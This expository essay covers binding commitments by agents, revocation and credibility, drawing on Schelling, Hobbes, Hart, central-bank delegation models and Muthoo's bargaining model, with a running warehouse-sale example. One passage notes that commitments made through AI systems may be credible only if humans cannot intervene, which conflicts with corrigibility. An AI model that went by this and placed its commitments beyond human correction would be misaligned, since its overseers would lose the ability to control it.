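# Binding commitments made for a principal and the principal's power to revoke them

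## What does it mean to bind a principal who can still say no?

A binding commitment made for a principal is a promise that an agent makes to an outside party, called the counterparty, and that the principal cannot later withdraw, or can withdraw only at some loss. The principal is the person or body the agent acts for, such as an individual, a company, a trade union or a state. The agent may be a person, such as a lawyer who settles a claim or a broker who bids for a building, or an AI system that negotiates for its user.

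The principal normally stays in charge of the agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American agency law, defines agency as a relationship in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent also has a duty to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. A counterparty is therefore dealing with someone whose instructions may change at short notice. If the principal can override the agent, that is, countermand what the agent has done or is about to do, it is unclear how far the counterparty can rely on the agent's commitments.

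Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that backing out would be impossible or would leave the actor significantly worse off. They call the commitment credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Since people can believe this for bad reasons, it is more useful to call a commitment credible only when the counterparty has good reason to expect the principal to keep it.

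Being credible is different from keeping one's word. In an example from Fileva (2012), in *T. Shelling. Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays*, Fred promises to bring home a newspaper so that Jane need not go out. Jane thinks Fred is absent-minded and buys one anyway, and that evening Fred arrives with the paper. Fred kept the promise, but it did not serve its purpose, which was to change what Jane expected and so what she did.

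### Why losing an option can help

In bargaining, having an extra option can do harm, although elsewhere it usually doesn't because one can decline to use it. The classic explanation is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Schelling looked at situations in which both sides would prefer any price within a range to no deal, but a better price for one side is worse for the other. At any price in the range, at least one side would have conceded more if it had to, and the other side knows this. Each side concedes only because it thinks the other will not, so reasoning about the range alone does not settle on a price. One side can settle it by voluntarily and irreversibly giving up some of its freedom, which is how, in Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

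Schelling's example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I will not go above $16,000" achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $16,500, the buyer would then gain $3,500 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so they would do better to walk away. The same holds at every higher price. The buyer can now truthfully say that they will not go above $16,000, and a seller who sees the bet can either take that price or keep the house.

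In a variant of the example, the buyer is an agent. A board of directors authorises the agent to pay at most $16,000, the directors cannot meet again for several months, and the agent cannot exceed the authority given. If the seller knows all this, the price is as firm as it was with the bet, although nobody stands to forfeit anything. The board keeps its right to change its mind but has no opportunity to use it before the negotiation ends.

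Schelling named two ways a bargaining agent adds to a principal's power to commit. The agent may have instructions that are hard or impossible to change, as the board's agent does, which helps only if the other side can see how rigid they are. Or the agent may have interests of its own. A motor insurer, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

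*The Strategy of Conflict*, in which Schelling (1980) developed these ideas, includes a small game that shows how a player can gain by using an agent with its own interests. Ann chooses between left and right, and Bob then replies. (The names are added here; the payoffs are Schelling's.) If Ann goes right, Bob's better reply pays Bob 1 and Ann 5, so Ann goes right. Suppose Bob instead irreversibly hands the reply to a third person, who earns more from the other reply, which would leave Ann with 2. Ann then goes left and gets 3, and Bob gets 5. Even if Bob has to pay the third person's 2 out of these winnings, he keeps 3 instead of 1. Bob gains only because the handover is irreversible. If he could take the decision back after Ann went right, he would, and Ann, knowing this, would go right.

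Schelling pointed out that the tactic has limits. It works only if the other side can see the commitment and understand it, and the committed side may demand more than the other can concede. Some commitments are also weaker than they look. The seller of the house could offer the third party to the bet a modest sum to let the buyer off, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Such a contract mostly moves the negotiation to another person, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or less willing to give way. Likewise, if the counterparty can reach an agent's principal by telephone, the agent's rigid instructions are of little use.

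### The warehouse

In the example used throughout, a buyer values a warehouse at 600,000 and the seller values it at 500,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, and their combined gain is 100,000. The buyer's agent makes a binding final offer of 520,000, under which the buyer would gain 80,000 and the seller 20,000. The next day the buyer wants to change the offer.

A final offer of 520,000 contains two commitments, one to pay 520,000 if the seller accepts and one to pay no more than that, so it matters whether the buyer later wants to go up or down. If the seller looks ready to walk away, the buyer might rather pay 550,000 than lose the building, and would then abandon the commitment to pay no more than 520,000. A buyer who has found something cheaper might want to come down to 505,000, which would mean abandoning the commitment to pay 520,000 if the seller accepts.

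The commitment to pay is a promise. Schelling suggests defining a promise as a commitment that the other party controls and can either enforce or release. Here, only the seller can release the buyer. Principals want to be able to make promises even though a promise is a burden once made. For example, Schelling observed that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Without that right, a company could not borrow, because no lender could enforce the debt.

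The buyer's commitment to pay no more than 520,000 is a demand. The seller must not have the power to release the buyer from it, because the seller would gladly do so at once. If the buyer raises its offer to 550,000, the seller gains 30,000 and has no reason to complain. The buyer loses the advantage of the final offer and will find it harder to make anyone believe its next one.

A threat, unlike a demand, is a commitment about how to respond. Schelling describes it as an assertion that one will respond to a certain action by doing something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. Suppose the agent adds that the buyer will bring a ruinous lawsuit over an old boundary dispute unless the seller accepts. If the buyer would profit from the lawsuit, this is only a warning, and the agent is passing on true information. If the lawsuit would cost the buyer more than it could win,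 it is a threat, and the seller has to ask what would make the buyer go through with it. Once the threat has failed, both sides would prefer that the buyer override it, and a seller who foresees this has little reason to take the threat seriously.

The three are often combined. A buyer's threat to sue if the seller refuses is useless without a promise not to sue if the seller accepts.

### Impossible to undo, or only costly

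Schelling uses "commitment" for quite different mechanisms. A driver who is going too fast to stop can no longer give way. A principal who has irrevocably handed the final decision to somebody else, as Bob did, is in much the same position. Other commitments leave the option open but attach a penalty to it, such as a forfeited bet or the embarrassment of backing down in public.

A penalty makes a commitment credible only if it is large enough. In one of Schelling's games, a player can secure a better outcome by attaching a penalty to the move that the opponent is counting on, but only if the penalty is greater than 2. If it is smaller, the opponent can see that the player would still give way and incur it, so the commitment only hurts the player. Similarly, the $5,000 forfeit in the house example works because it exceeds the $4,000 gap between the buyer's offer and true limit. With a $1,000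 forfeit, the buyer would still have paid up to $19,000 to avoid losing the house, and a seller who knew the figures could have held out for that price.

Commitments of this weaker sort are common in bargaining. *Commitment Tactics* (2009), a chapter on bargaining theory, calls them partial, meaning that a party can revoke them but may lose something by doing so. In a more recent model, presented in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), players' power to commit comes entirely from what they would lose by conceding, and it can depend on what they demand. A commitment's revocation cost is what the principal loses by abandoning it. Revocation is impossible in the limiting case, where the loss is so great that no principal would ever accept it.

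### What the principal takes back

"Revoke" can refer to at least three acts by a principal, with very different consequences for the seller of the warehouse.

The buyer may dismiss the agent, or tell it to make no more offers. This withdraws the agent's authority for the future. Under the rules that the American Law Institute set out, a principal can do this at any time, whatever the principal and agent may have agreed between themselves, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. (There is an exception for certain powers that secure a debt or other duty, where the power exists to protect its holder or a third person.)

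The buyer may instead keep the agent and cancel an instruction that the agent has not yet carried out. For example, the buyer tells the agent in the morning to offer 520,000, then at noon, before the agent has sent the offer, tells it to wait. The agent should wait, because the seller has not heard about the offer or acted on it.

The buyer may instead try to withdraw an obligation it already owes the seller. Suppose the seller has accepted the 520,000, or has paid the buyer to hold the offer open for a month. The buyer cannot cancel this obligation by telling its own agent to withdraw, because it owes the obligation to the seller. The buyer can refuse to perform, but that breaks the commitment, and the seller keeps whatever claim the breach gives. Under India's Contract Act of 1872, a principal may withdraw an agent's authority before the agent has exercised it, but doing so does not cancel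 obligations arising from what the agent has already done.

A principal can always revoke an agent's authority and still be bound by a commitment the agent has already made. In the warehouse example, the buyer can dismiss the agent on Tuesday and still owe the seller what the agent promised on Monday. An agent's obedience does not free the principal from obligations either. The agent can obey an order to stop negotiating while the buyer's debt to the seller remains.

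Some conflicts remain, most plainly over demands and threats. When the buyer's ceiling of 520,000 rests only on the agent's instructions, the buyer has no obligation to the seller that could survive a change in those instructions. The ceiling is firm only to the extent that the buyer cannot or will not issue new ones, so any control the buyer keeps weakens the agent's bargaining position. Hammond and colleagues see the same trade-off in AI systems. Commitments made through them may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to machines. That incentive is hard to reconcile with the wish for corrigible AI systems, meaning systems that accept correction from the people responsible for them.

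Promises also leave a conflict when keeping one requires a further act by the agent. Suppose the seller has accepted, only the agent can release the money, and the buyer tells the agent not to. The obligation to the seller stands, but the agent owes its duty to the buyer, and someone has to decide whether the agent should follow an instruction to break a promise. A third difficulty arises when the seller does not know what has passed between the buyer and the agent. The agent may make the offer after the buyer has withdrawn the agent's authority, and the seller may reasonably believe the agent still has it.

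When the buyer calls the day after the offer and wants a different price, there are three separate questions. Should the seller believe that 520,000 is final? Did the agent have authority to make a final offer? Should the agent now do what the buyer says? Answering one does not answer the others. The buyer may have authorised the offer in full and in writing, and the seller may still be right to doubt that the price is final, knowing that the buyer can raise it with one call. The seller may have good grounds to believe an offer that the agent had no permission to make. And the agent may be right to stop when the buyer says stop, even if the buyer then has to compensate the seller.

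## Can a principal who keeps full control be bound at all?

The buyer of the warehouse can promise through an agent today to pay 520,000 and overrule the agent tomorrow. According to an old argument in political philosophy, people who can free themselves from an obligation whenever they like do not really have one. If the argument applies to the buyer, the agent's promise has never bound the buyer, however firmly the agent worded it.

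### Hobbes on releasing oneself

The argument comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). In *Of Civill Lawes*, the chapter on the law of the state, Hobbes asks whether a sovereign (the person or assembly with final authority in a state) has to obey the state's own laws. Hobbes thinks not, for these reasons:

1. Only the sovereign can make laws, and only the sovereign can repeal them.
2. So the sovereign can get free of any troublesome law by repealing it.
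3. Anyone who can be free at will is free already.
4. So the sovereign was not subject to the law even before repealing it.

Hobbes adds a shorter argument that applies to anyone. Whoever can impose an obligation can also lift it, so someone who owes an obligation only to himself can escape it at any moment. Hobbes concludes that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". For example, a person who makes a New Year's resolution to give up wine for January and changes their mind on the tenth may be weak-willed, but they have not broken an obligation to anyone.

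The third step is the doubtful one. Suppose a parliament sets a speed limit and one of its members breaks it that evening. The member owes the fine even though parliament could repeal the limit the following week. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses how legislators can bind themselves in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). One common explanation is that legislators acting officially give orders to a group that includes themselves as private persons. Hart does not object to this explanation, but points out that it relies on a rule for how to legislate as well as on orders. Legislators act officially only when they follow that rule.

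If repeal takes a procedure, a law binds even people who want to be free of it until someone calls a meeting and wins a vote. The gap between wanting to be free and being free is smallest for a single ruler whose word is law, so Hobbes's third step is most plausible there. The buyer of the warehouse is in nearly the same position with its own agent, since it can change the agent's instructions with one telephone call.

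### Two kinds of unlimited power

Hobbes also assumes that a sovereign has the same power every day. Later in *The Concept of Law*, Hart distinguishes two ways a parliament could be all-powerful. A parliament with *continuing* omnipotence can make or repeal any law throughout its existence, so it can never reduce the power of a later parliament. A parliament with *self-embracing* omnipotence can do anything, including permanently limit itself, but it can use that last power only once. Hart compares this to an old puzzle about whether God could give up being all-powerful.

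Britain's traditional doctrine is the continuing kind. According to a student guide from Oxford University Press, Parliament has the right to make or repeal any law but cannot prevent a future parliament from doing the same. On Hart's account, which kind of power a parliament has depends on the rule that its courts and officials in fact accept, and this inability doesn't follow from the meaning of unlimited power, although lawyers sometimes present it as if it did.

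Both kinds are coherent. A contradiction arises only if a parliament is supposed to be able to limit itself permanently and still keep all its power afterwards. But each kind has a drawback. Suppose a parliament offers investors a permanent tax exemption for building a canal. If its power is continuing, the investors know that the next parliament may repeal the exemption, so they may not invest. If its power is self-embracing, it can make the exemption permanent and get its canal, but later voters cannot end the exemption even if the canal company becomes the richest business in the country.

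Self-embracing power is an exception to Hobbes's claim that whoever can bind can release, because using the power to bind also uses up the power to release. Bob used such a power in the game described earlier when he irreversibly handed his decision to a third person. So Hobbes's argument doesn't prove that a principal with full control can never bind itself, only that it can't do so by its own decision alone if it intends to keep full control.

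In an intermediate case, a parliament might pass a law that only a two-thirds majority can repeal. Hart would say that some such rules redefine what it takes to legislate without reducing parliament's power, though he would admit that the line between redefining and binding is not sharp. The label matters less to an investor than how likely two thirds of a future parliament are to vote for repeal.

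### Obligations that somebody else holds

Hobbes's conclusion concerns a person bound to himself only. The usual solution is to owe the obligation to someone else, who then has the power to release it. Hobbes accepts this for covenants, meaning agreements that at least one side has still to perform. In another chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, he gives only two ways to get free of a covenant, which are to perform it or to be forgiven by the other party. Forgiveness returns the right that the covenant transferred to the other party. Hobbes also holds that an earlier covenant makes a conflicting later one void, because someone who has given away a right no longer has it to give to anyone else.

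More recent philosophers explain promises in a similar way. In *Promises and Obligations* (1977), Joseph Raz treats promising as the use of a *normative power*, an ability to change one's obligations by communicating an intention to change them. He says a promise also excludes some of the reasons that would otherwise count. If the buyer finds a cheaper warehouse after the seller has accepted, the saving would normally be a good reason to switch, but the promise is meant to stop the buyer from acting on such reasons.

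In *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), David Owens thinks that people who receive a promise value the authority it gives them, as well as any information about what the promisor will do. This authority is the right to decide whether the promisor must do what was promised. In the newspaper example, Fred's promise gave Jane no useful information, but on Owens's view he was still obliged to bring the paper, and only Jane could release him.

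This is why the buyer can keep full control of its agent and still owe the seller the price. Similarly, a ruler who can repeal any domestic law may still have obligations to other states. Hobbes writes that a weak prince who makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one out of fear has to keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises.

Whether the other side should believe the promise is a separate matter. Hobbes thought that nothing is easier to break than a person's word, and that promises get their strength from fear of the consequences of breaking them. He held that where no common power can compel performance, reasonable suspicion voids an agreement that neither side has begun to carry out. For him, the suspicion must arise after the agreement is made, because an earlier suspicion did not stop the parties from promising.

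This way out also works only for promises. If the buyer commits to pay no more than 520,000 but promises this to nobody else, it is bound only to itself, and Hobbes's argument applies in full. Schelling's bet avoids this problem because the buyer owes the forfeit to a third party who has no wish to cancel it.

### When an agent makes the promise

If people who promise are using a power over their own obligations, it is not obvious that someone else can use that power for them. The buyer may be asleep when the agent promises 520,000 and may never have thought about that figure. On a strict reading of Raz's account, the buyer has not communicated any intention to take on that obligation.

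Hobbes sees no difficulty in binding the principal. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated* he calls the agent an "actor" and the principal an "author". He says that a covenant the agent makes with authority binds the principal as much as if the principal had made it in person, but only as far as the commission goes. A counterparty who deals with an agent without knowing the extent of the agent's authority does so at their own risk. If the agent only pretends to have authority, the covenant binds the agent alone.

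The best argument for Hobbes's view is that the principal did intend to be bound by whatever the agent promised within certain limits. People also accept obligations this way without agents. Two neighbours who agree to split a bill according to the toss of a coin are both bound by the result, although neither of them chose it. Similarly, a buyer who authorises any price up to 550,000 has accepted in advance an obligation whose exact terms the agent will decide. The seller has received the same right as it would have from the buyer in person, and only the seller can give it up.

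A buyer who breaks a promise because the agent forgot to mention it owes the seller the same thing as a buyer who made the promise in person and ignored it, but is less to blame. Hobbes also holds that if an agent has covenanted to obey and the principal orders a wrong, the wrong is the principal's, and the agent would do wrong by refusing. Many people would reject this, since it lets an agent do almost anything under orders, but it again puts the obligation to the outside party on the principal.

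A promise that the principal makes *to its own agent* is much less useful. Suppose the buyer promises the agent not to interfere with the negotiation. The agent can release the buyer from that promise, and probably will if asked, because it works for the buyer. The seller cannot prevent this. Economists have argued over a very similar arrangement between governments and central banks.

### Does delegation only move the problem?

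Governments want people to expect low inflation, because firms and unions then set modest prices and wages for the coming year. Once those are fixed, the government can raise output for a while by letting inflation run higher than expected. People foresee this and set higher wages from the start, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra output. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan at the start is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

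A popular remedy is to delegate the decision to a central bank that dislikes inflation more than the government does, or that is penalized for it. Here the government is the principal, the bank is the agent, and the firms and unions are the counterparty. The firms and unions have no right to low inflation that they could enforce or waive, so the government comes close to being bound only to itself.

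In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), the economist Bennett McCallum objected that a contract between the government and the central bank only relocates the temptation to inflate. If the lack of any way to commit is a problem for the bank, it is also a problem for the bank and the government taken together. The government that would have broken its promise about inflation can break its contract with the bank instead.

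The other fallacy in McCallum's title is the belief that a central bank with no means of committing itself must give in to temptation and produce high inflation. A bank can respond to booms and slumps while keeping average inflation low, because the strength of its response need not affect the average. So a principal or agent who is free to misbehave may still have a good record, and a counterparty can reasonably rely on it. This is enough for credibility as defined earlier, even though nobody is bound.

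### Jensen's model

McCallum's objection is strongest if the government loses nothing by taking its power back. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, examined what happens if it does lose something. Rotondi (2000), in a reply with the same title, sets out the model in four steps. The government announces a penalty that the central banker will suffer for inflation. Firms and unions form expectations and set wages. The government then decides what penalty to actually apply, and finally the banker chooses the inflation rate.

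The government's loss in each period is

π² + λ(y − y\*)² + φ(f − a)²

where π is inflation, y is output relative to its normal level, y\* is the higher output the government would like, a is the announced penalty and f is the penalty it really applies. The weight λ measures how much the government cares about output, and φ measures how much it costs to depart from the announcement. Jensen calls this a reappointment cost, though it stands for any change to the arrangement. Because the difference is squared, a small change costs proportionally less than a big one. The banker has the same first two terms and, in place of the third, the penalty 2fπ. Output rises above normal only if inflation is higher than people expected, so y = α(π − expected inflation).

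Suppose α = λ = 1 and y\* = 4 (illustrative figures, not Jensen's). If the government runs policy itself, inflation is 4 and output is normal, so the loss is 16 + 16 = 32. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, the loss would be 16. A penalty of 4 on the banker would achieve this if the government applied it.

The government always prefers to apply less than it announced when the time comes, and the public anticipates this. With φ = 0.25, it applies a third of what it announced. If it announced 12, it would apply 4 and inflation would be zero, but departing from the announcement would add 0.25 × 8² = 16 to the loss, bringing the total to 32 again. The best it can do is announce 6 and apply 2, which gives inflation of 2 and a total loss of 24.

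| Weight on the cost of changes (φ) | Penalty announced | Penalty applied | Inflation | Patience needed for zero inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.98 |

In McCallum's case, shown in the first row, changes cost nothing, so the government applies no penalty and delegation achieves nothing. Inflation falls as the cost of changes rises, but it reaches zero only if the cost is infinite. So in this model, a principal who can take its power back at a cost gets part of the benefit of commitment, contrary to Hobbes's all-or-nothing conclusion.

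The last column of the table contains Jensen's more surprising result. Suppose that the same situation recurs every year, and that people who have been caught out once expect the bad outcome for the whole of the following year. The government may then keep inflation at zero to protect its reputation, if it is patient enough, meaning that it gives enough weight to next year's losses relative to this year's. In the example, a government that runs policy itself gains 8 by springing a surprise and loses 16 the next year, so it keeps its word if it gives next year at least half the weight of this one. With delegation and φ = 0.25, it gains about 5.3 and loses 8, so it needs a weight of about two thirds. Delegation cuts the gain from a surprise by a third, but it cuts the loss that follows by half. A government with a patience of 0.6 could therefore keep a promise of zero inflation if it ran policy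 itself, but not if it delegated to a central bank.

The result depends on the assumption that the penalty for cheating is one year of distrust, with the bank still in place. The calculation would change if, for instance, people responded to a broken arrangement by ignoring central bank announcements for a decade.

### Replies to McCallum and Jensen

The economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, who had helped develop the contract approach, answered McCallum in 1997. According to Rotondi, they replied that the arrangement has to be hard to change only while existing wage and price contracts last. Schelling's board of directors was also bound only temporarily, since it could not meet again until after the sale.

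Rotondi's own reply gives the banker a reputation to protect. The banker announces an inflation target before people form their expectations, and intends to meet it whether or not the government later changes the penalty. If everyone knows this, the government gains nothing by changing the penalty, since no surprise inflation will follow and the change itself is costly. Rotondi proves that, with this reputation at stake, φ needs to exceed a threshold that is always below one half when the government is too impatient to keep its own promise. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* similarly concludes that delegation can make zero inflation possible where impatience would otherwise rule it out.

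This depends heavily on one official, because the reputation belongs to the banker. A government that can replace the banker with someone more pliable can get rid of that reputation. Rotondi also reports a related objection from Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff that the government could secretly compensate the banker for any penalty, much as the seller of Schelling's house could pay off the other party to the bet.

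Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, grants McCallum's premise and asks whether delegation could still be worthwhile. A government promises to pay a firm for completing a project, but would rather not pay once the work is done. It can write the promise into law at some cost, and would face the same cost again to undo the law. It can protect a bureaucrat's decision about the payment in the same way and at the same cost. If the government knows from the outset what the project is worth, the two methods give the same result, and McCallum is right.

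A fixed promise and delegation to a bureaucrat differ if the project may turn out to be worth less than the government hoped. A fixed promise then pays too much for a bad project. A bureaucrat can pay less for a bad project, and the firm, which learns the project's value before starting work, then puts less effort into it. Because the bureaucrat avoids this waste, the government has reason to spend more on legal protection than it would for a fixed promise, even though the same spending buys no stronger protection. The firm can count on a higher maximum payment but is less sure of getting it.

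Another reply is that there may be no single principal. Hobbes insisted that the sovereign's will is one will, even if the sovereign is an assembly, but modern governments often need several bodies to agree before a law can change. Perino cites work by Peter Moser and by Philip Keefer and David Stasavage, who found that delegation does improve commitment where bodies with different aims can each veto a change. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) similarly argue against McCallum that political institutions can slow down the rewriting of a delegation contract, reduce what anyone gains from it or prevent it. They give the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. All the bodies together could still take the power back, but a counterparty may reasonably doubt that they will ever agree to do so.

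McCallum continued to defend independent central banks for a different reason. When a bank loosens policy, output and employment begin to rise within two or three months, but inflation follows only after a year or two, so an impatient policymaker will loosen too much. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, McCallum (2010) argues that shielding the bank from day-to-day politics lets it take the later effects into account. On this view, the bank can look further ahead as long as the government leaves it alone.

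It is uncertain how long governments will leave central banks independent. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) point out that governments still play a major part in appointing central bankers, and that recent episodes in Turkey and the United States suggest that independence may be more fragile than economists once believed. They ask whether politicians facing elections have their own reasons to appoint bankers who are tough on inflation, or whether the spread of independent central banks owed more to historical coincidence.

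## What is a commitment worth if it can be revoked at a price?

In Jensen's model, a government that can rewrite its central bank's contract at some loss to itself still gets part of the benefit of commitment. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) reaches a similar result for bargaining, where a party gets a larger share the more it would lose by backing down from its demand. Applied to the warehouse, the model shows how large this loss would have to be for the buyer's final offer of 520,000 to hold.

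### How the bargaining ends without commitments

When the two sides' demands conflict, Muthoo uses the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The solution is the agreement that gives the largest product when the two sides' gains, each measured against having no deal, are multiplied together. If the buyer and the seller of the warehouse divide their combined gain of 100,000 equally, the product, with gains in thousands, is 50 × 50 = 2,500. A division of 60 to 40 gives 2,400, and 80 to 20 gives 1,600. The equal division has the largest product, so the price is 550,000.

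Nash derived the rule from four conditions:

- The agreement should leave no possible gain unused.
- It should treat the two sides alike if their positions are alike.
- It should not depend on the units in which each side's gain is measured.
- It should stay the same if some of the agreements that were not chosen become unavailable.

Maximizing the product is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Real bargainers might also end up near this solution. In economist Ariel Rubinstein's model, two sides take turns making offers, and an agreement is worth less to both the later they reach it. If they are equally patient and little time passes between offers, they agree on almost exactly the division that Nash's rule selects. According to Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012), Muthoo later relied on this result to justify using the rule.

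The rule can also be stated in percentages. When the gain is divided equally, moving 1,000 from the buyer to the seller costs the buyer 2% of its gain and adds 2% to the seller's, so there is no reason to move it. When the buyer has 80% and the seller 20%, the same 1,000 is 1.25% of the buyer's gain but 5% of the seller's, so the rule moves money towards the seller. A cost of backing down changes these percentages.

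### Adding a cost of backing down

In Muthoo's model, the two sides announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each side gets at least what it asked for. If they add up to more than there is to divide, at least one side has to accept less than it demanded. In the simplest version, a bargainer who demanded z and settles for x is left with

x − k(z − x)

where k is the revocation cost for each unit conceded. For example, a buyer with k = 3 who demands 80,000 and settles for 70,000 loses a further 30,000 for backing down, and is left with 40,000. Muthoo applies Nash's rule to what the two sides have left after paying these costs.

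Suppose the buyer has k = 3 and demands 80,000, while the seller asks for half and can back down at no cost. At a division of 80 to 20, moving 1,000 to the seller would now cost the buyer 4,000, the 1,000 itself plus 3,000 in revocation costs. That is 5% of the buyer's 80,000, and the seller's gain of 1,000 is also 5% of its 20,000, so the division stays at 80 to 20. The buyer gets everything it demanded, and the price is 520,000.

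With this revocation cost, the buyer's best demand is 80,000. If it asked for 90,000, it would get 83,750 under the rule but pay 18,750 for backing down, leaving it with 65,000. If it asked for 70,000, it would get 70,000.

The general formula takes four steps. Let k be the buyer's revocation cost and m the seller's.

1. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own demand, the demands add up to exactly the amount available. If they added up to less, either side could ask for more. If they added up to more, at least one side would be paying a revocation cost that it could avoid by asking for less. (A side that can back down for nothing may ask for more than it gets, but this does not affect the division.)
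2. Now suppose the buyer asks for slightly more, so that both sides claim the same small sum. Each unit of that sum is worth 1 + k to the buyer, who gets the unit and also avoids the cost of conceding it. For the same reason, each unit is worth 1 + m to the seller.
3. Nash's rule gives the disputed sum to the side for which it is the larger percentage gain. The buyer therefore wins it if (1 + k) divided by the buyer's share is greater than (1 + m) divided by the seller's share. If it is smaller, the seller could win by asking for more.
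4. Neither side can gain only if the two ratios are equal, which means that the shares are in the proportion (1 + k) to (1 + m).

The buyer's share of the total is therefore

(1 + k) / (2 + k + m)

| Buyer's revocation cost (k) | Buyer's gain if the seller backs down for nothing (m = 0) | Price | Buyer's gain if the seller has m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 550,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 66,700 | 533,300 | 33,300 |
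| 3 | 80,000 | 520,000 | 50,000 |
| 9 | 90,900 | 509,100 | 71,400 |

Raising k from 0 to 3 gains the buyer 30,000 when the seller has no such cost, but raising it from 3 to 9 gains only about 11,000 more. No finite cost gets the buyer the whole 100,000. If both sides have a cost of 3, the price is 550,000 again, and neither gains anything from its commitment.

In equilibrium, nobody pays the revocation cost. The buyer benefits from the prospect of a loss it never suffers, much as the buyer in Schelling's example benefits from a bet it doesn't lose. This result holds only if both sides know both costs and nothing changes after they make their demands.

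It also depends on what happens after the demands conflict. According to Dutta's thesis, Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar replaced Nash's rule with rounds of alternating offers in 2005 and found that the bargainers avoid waste completely only in the limiting case where they lose nothing from delay.

### Leaving the bargainers to decide for themselves

Dutta's thesis studies the opposite case, with no further negotiation. If the two sides' demands conflict, each either sticks to its own demand or accepts the other's offer, again at a cost for each unit conceded. If both stick, there is no deal.

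This model allows a range of outcomes. In the linear version, the buyer's share can be anything from k/(1 + k + m) to (1 + k)/(1 + k + m). If neither side has a revocation cost, every division is possible. If the buyer has k = 3 and the seller has none, the buyer gets between 75,000 and the full 100,000. A revocation cost therefore raises the buyer's minimum share but does not determine the exact share.

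The buyer can demand only a limited amount, because a greedy demand strengthens the seller's commitment. Suppose k = 3 and m = 1, so that the buyer can get at most 80,000, but it demands 90,000, leaving the seller 10,000. The seller can respond by demanding 21,000, which is 11,000 more than it has been offered. If it then accepted the buyer's offer, it would receive 10,000 and pay 11,000 for backing down, so it would rather have no deal. The buyer would still net 46,000 by accepting the seller's terms (79,000 less 33,000 for backing down), so it gives way. Had the buyer demanded 80,000, the seller would have needed to demand more than 40,000 before it preferred no deal to the buyer's offer, and the buyer would then have preferred no deal too.

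In Dutta's later model, two sides that both stick to their demands can make new ones, but waiting reduces what they get. Patience then helps a bargainer much as a revocation cost does. Suppose both sides have the same very high revocation cost, but each round of delay takes away 1% of what the buyer will eventually get and 2% of what the seller will. The buyer then gets two thirds of the total. This holds for bargainers who know each other well enough never to settle into a course of action that both would rather abandon. Strangers may begin with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds.

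Commitments that are too hard to revoke can also delay a deal. *Partially revocable commitments in a negotiation with a deadline* (Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina, 2004) studies a seller who faces a penalty for accepting less than an offer it has already refused. One reason the paper gives for the penalty is that a representative would find it hard to explain to the principal why it took a worse offer than one it had turned down. A generous offer is therefore risky for the buyer, because if the seller refuses it, it becomes the seller's new minimum. If the seller cannot retreat far from that minimum, a patient buyer makes no serious offers and waits for the deadline or for the seller to propose something.

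An immediate agreement becomes possible if the seller can retreat further. For example, a seller that loses one extra unit for each unit it retreats must be able to go down to half of the offer it refused. Calabuig and colleagues found that the seller still benefits from a commitment this weak. A union or company that wants more bargaining power therefore does not need to make its position immovable, and may reach an agreement sooner if it does not.

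### Who would bear the loss?

In these models, the bargainer who decides whether to back down also bears the cost of doing so. With an agent, the decision and the cost may fall to different parties. Suppose the warehouse buyer's agent loses 3 of its bonus for every 1 the price rises above 520,000. If only the agent can raise the offer, and it values the buyer's money as much as its own, the relevant cost is k = 3 and the offer holds. If the buyer can raise the offer without the agent, and faces no penalty for doing so, the relevant cost is k = 0. The seller can then ignore the agent, call the buyer and expect a price of 550,000, the same as if the agent had no such bonus.

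If the buyer's contract with the agent obliges it to make up half of the lost bonus, the buyer's own revocation cost is 1.5, and by Muthoo's formula it would get about 71,400. If the buyer needs the agent's consent to raise the price and must compensate the agent in full to get it, the buyer's cost is 3 again. So an agent's personal stake can strengthen the buyer's position, but only if the buyer must compensate the agent for the loss to override the agent.

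This helps to explain a union negotiating tactic that Schelling described and *Commitment Tactics* uses as an example of a partial commitment. The union wants a wage of $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that management could pay $2, and even that negotiators who got much less would be incompetent. The officials could then lose their positions if they accepted $1.60. That loss would fall on the agents, but the tactic can work because the members, who are the principal, now want $2 as well. Management therefore gains nothing by appealing to the members directly. If the members were privately happy with $1.60, management could ask for a ballot on its offer, and the risk to the officials' jobs would matter much less.

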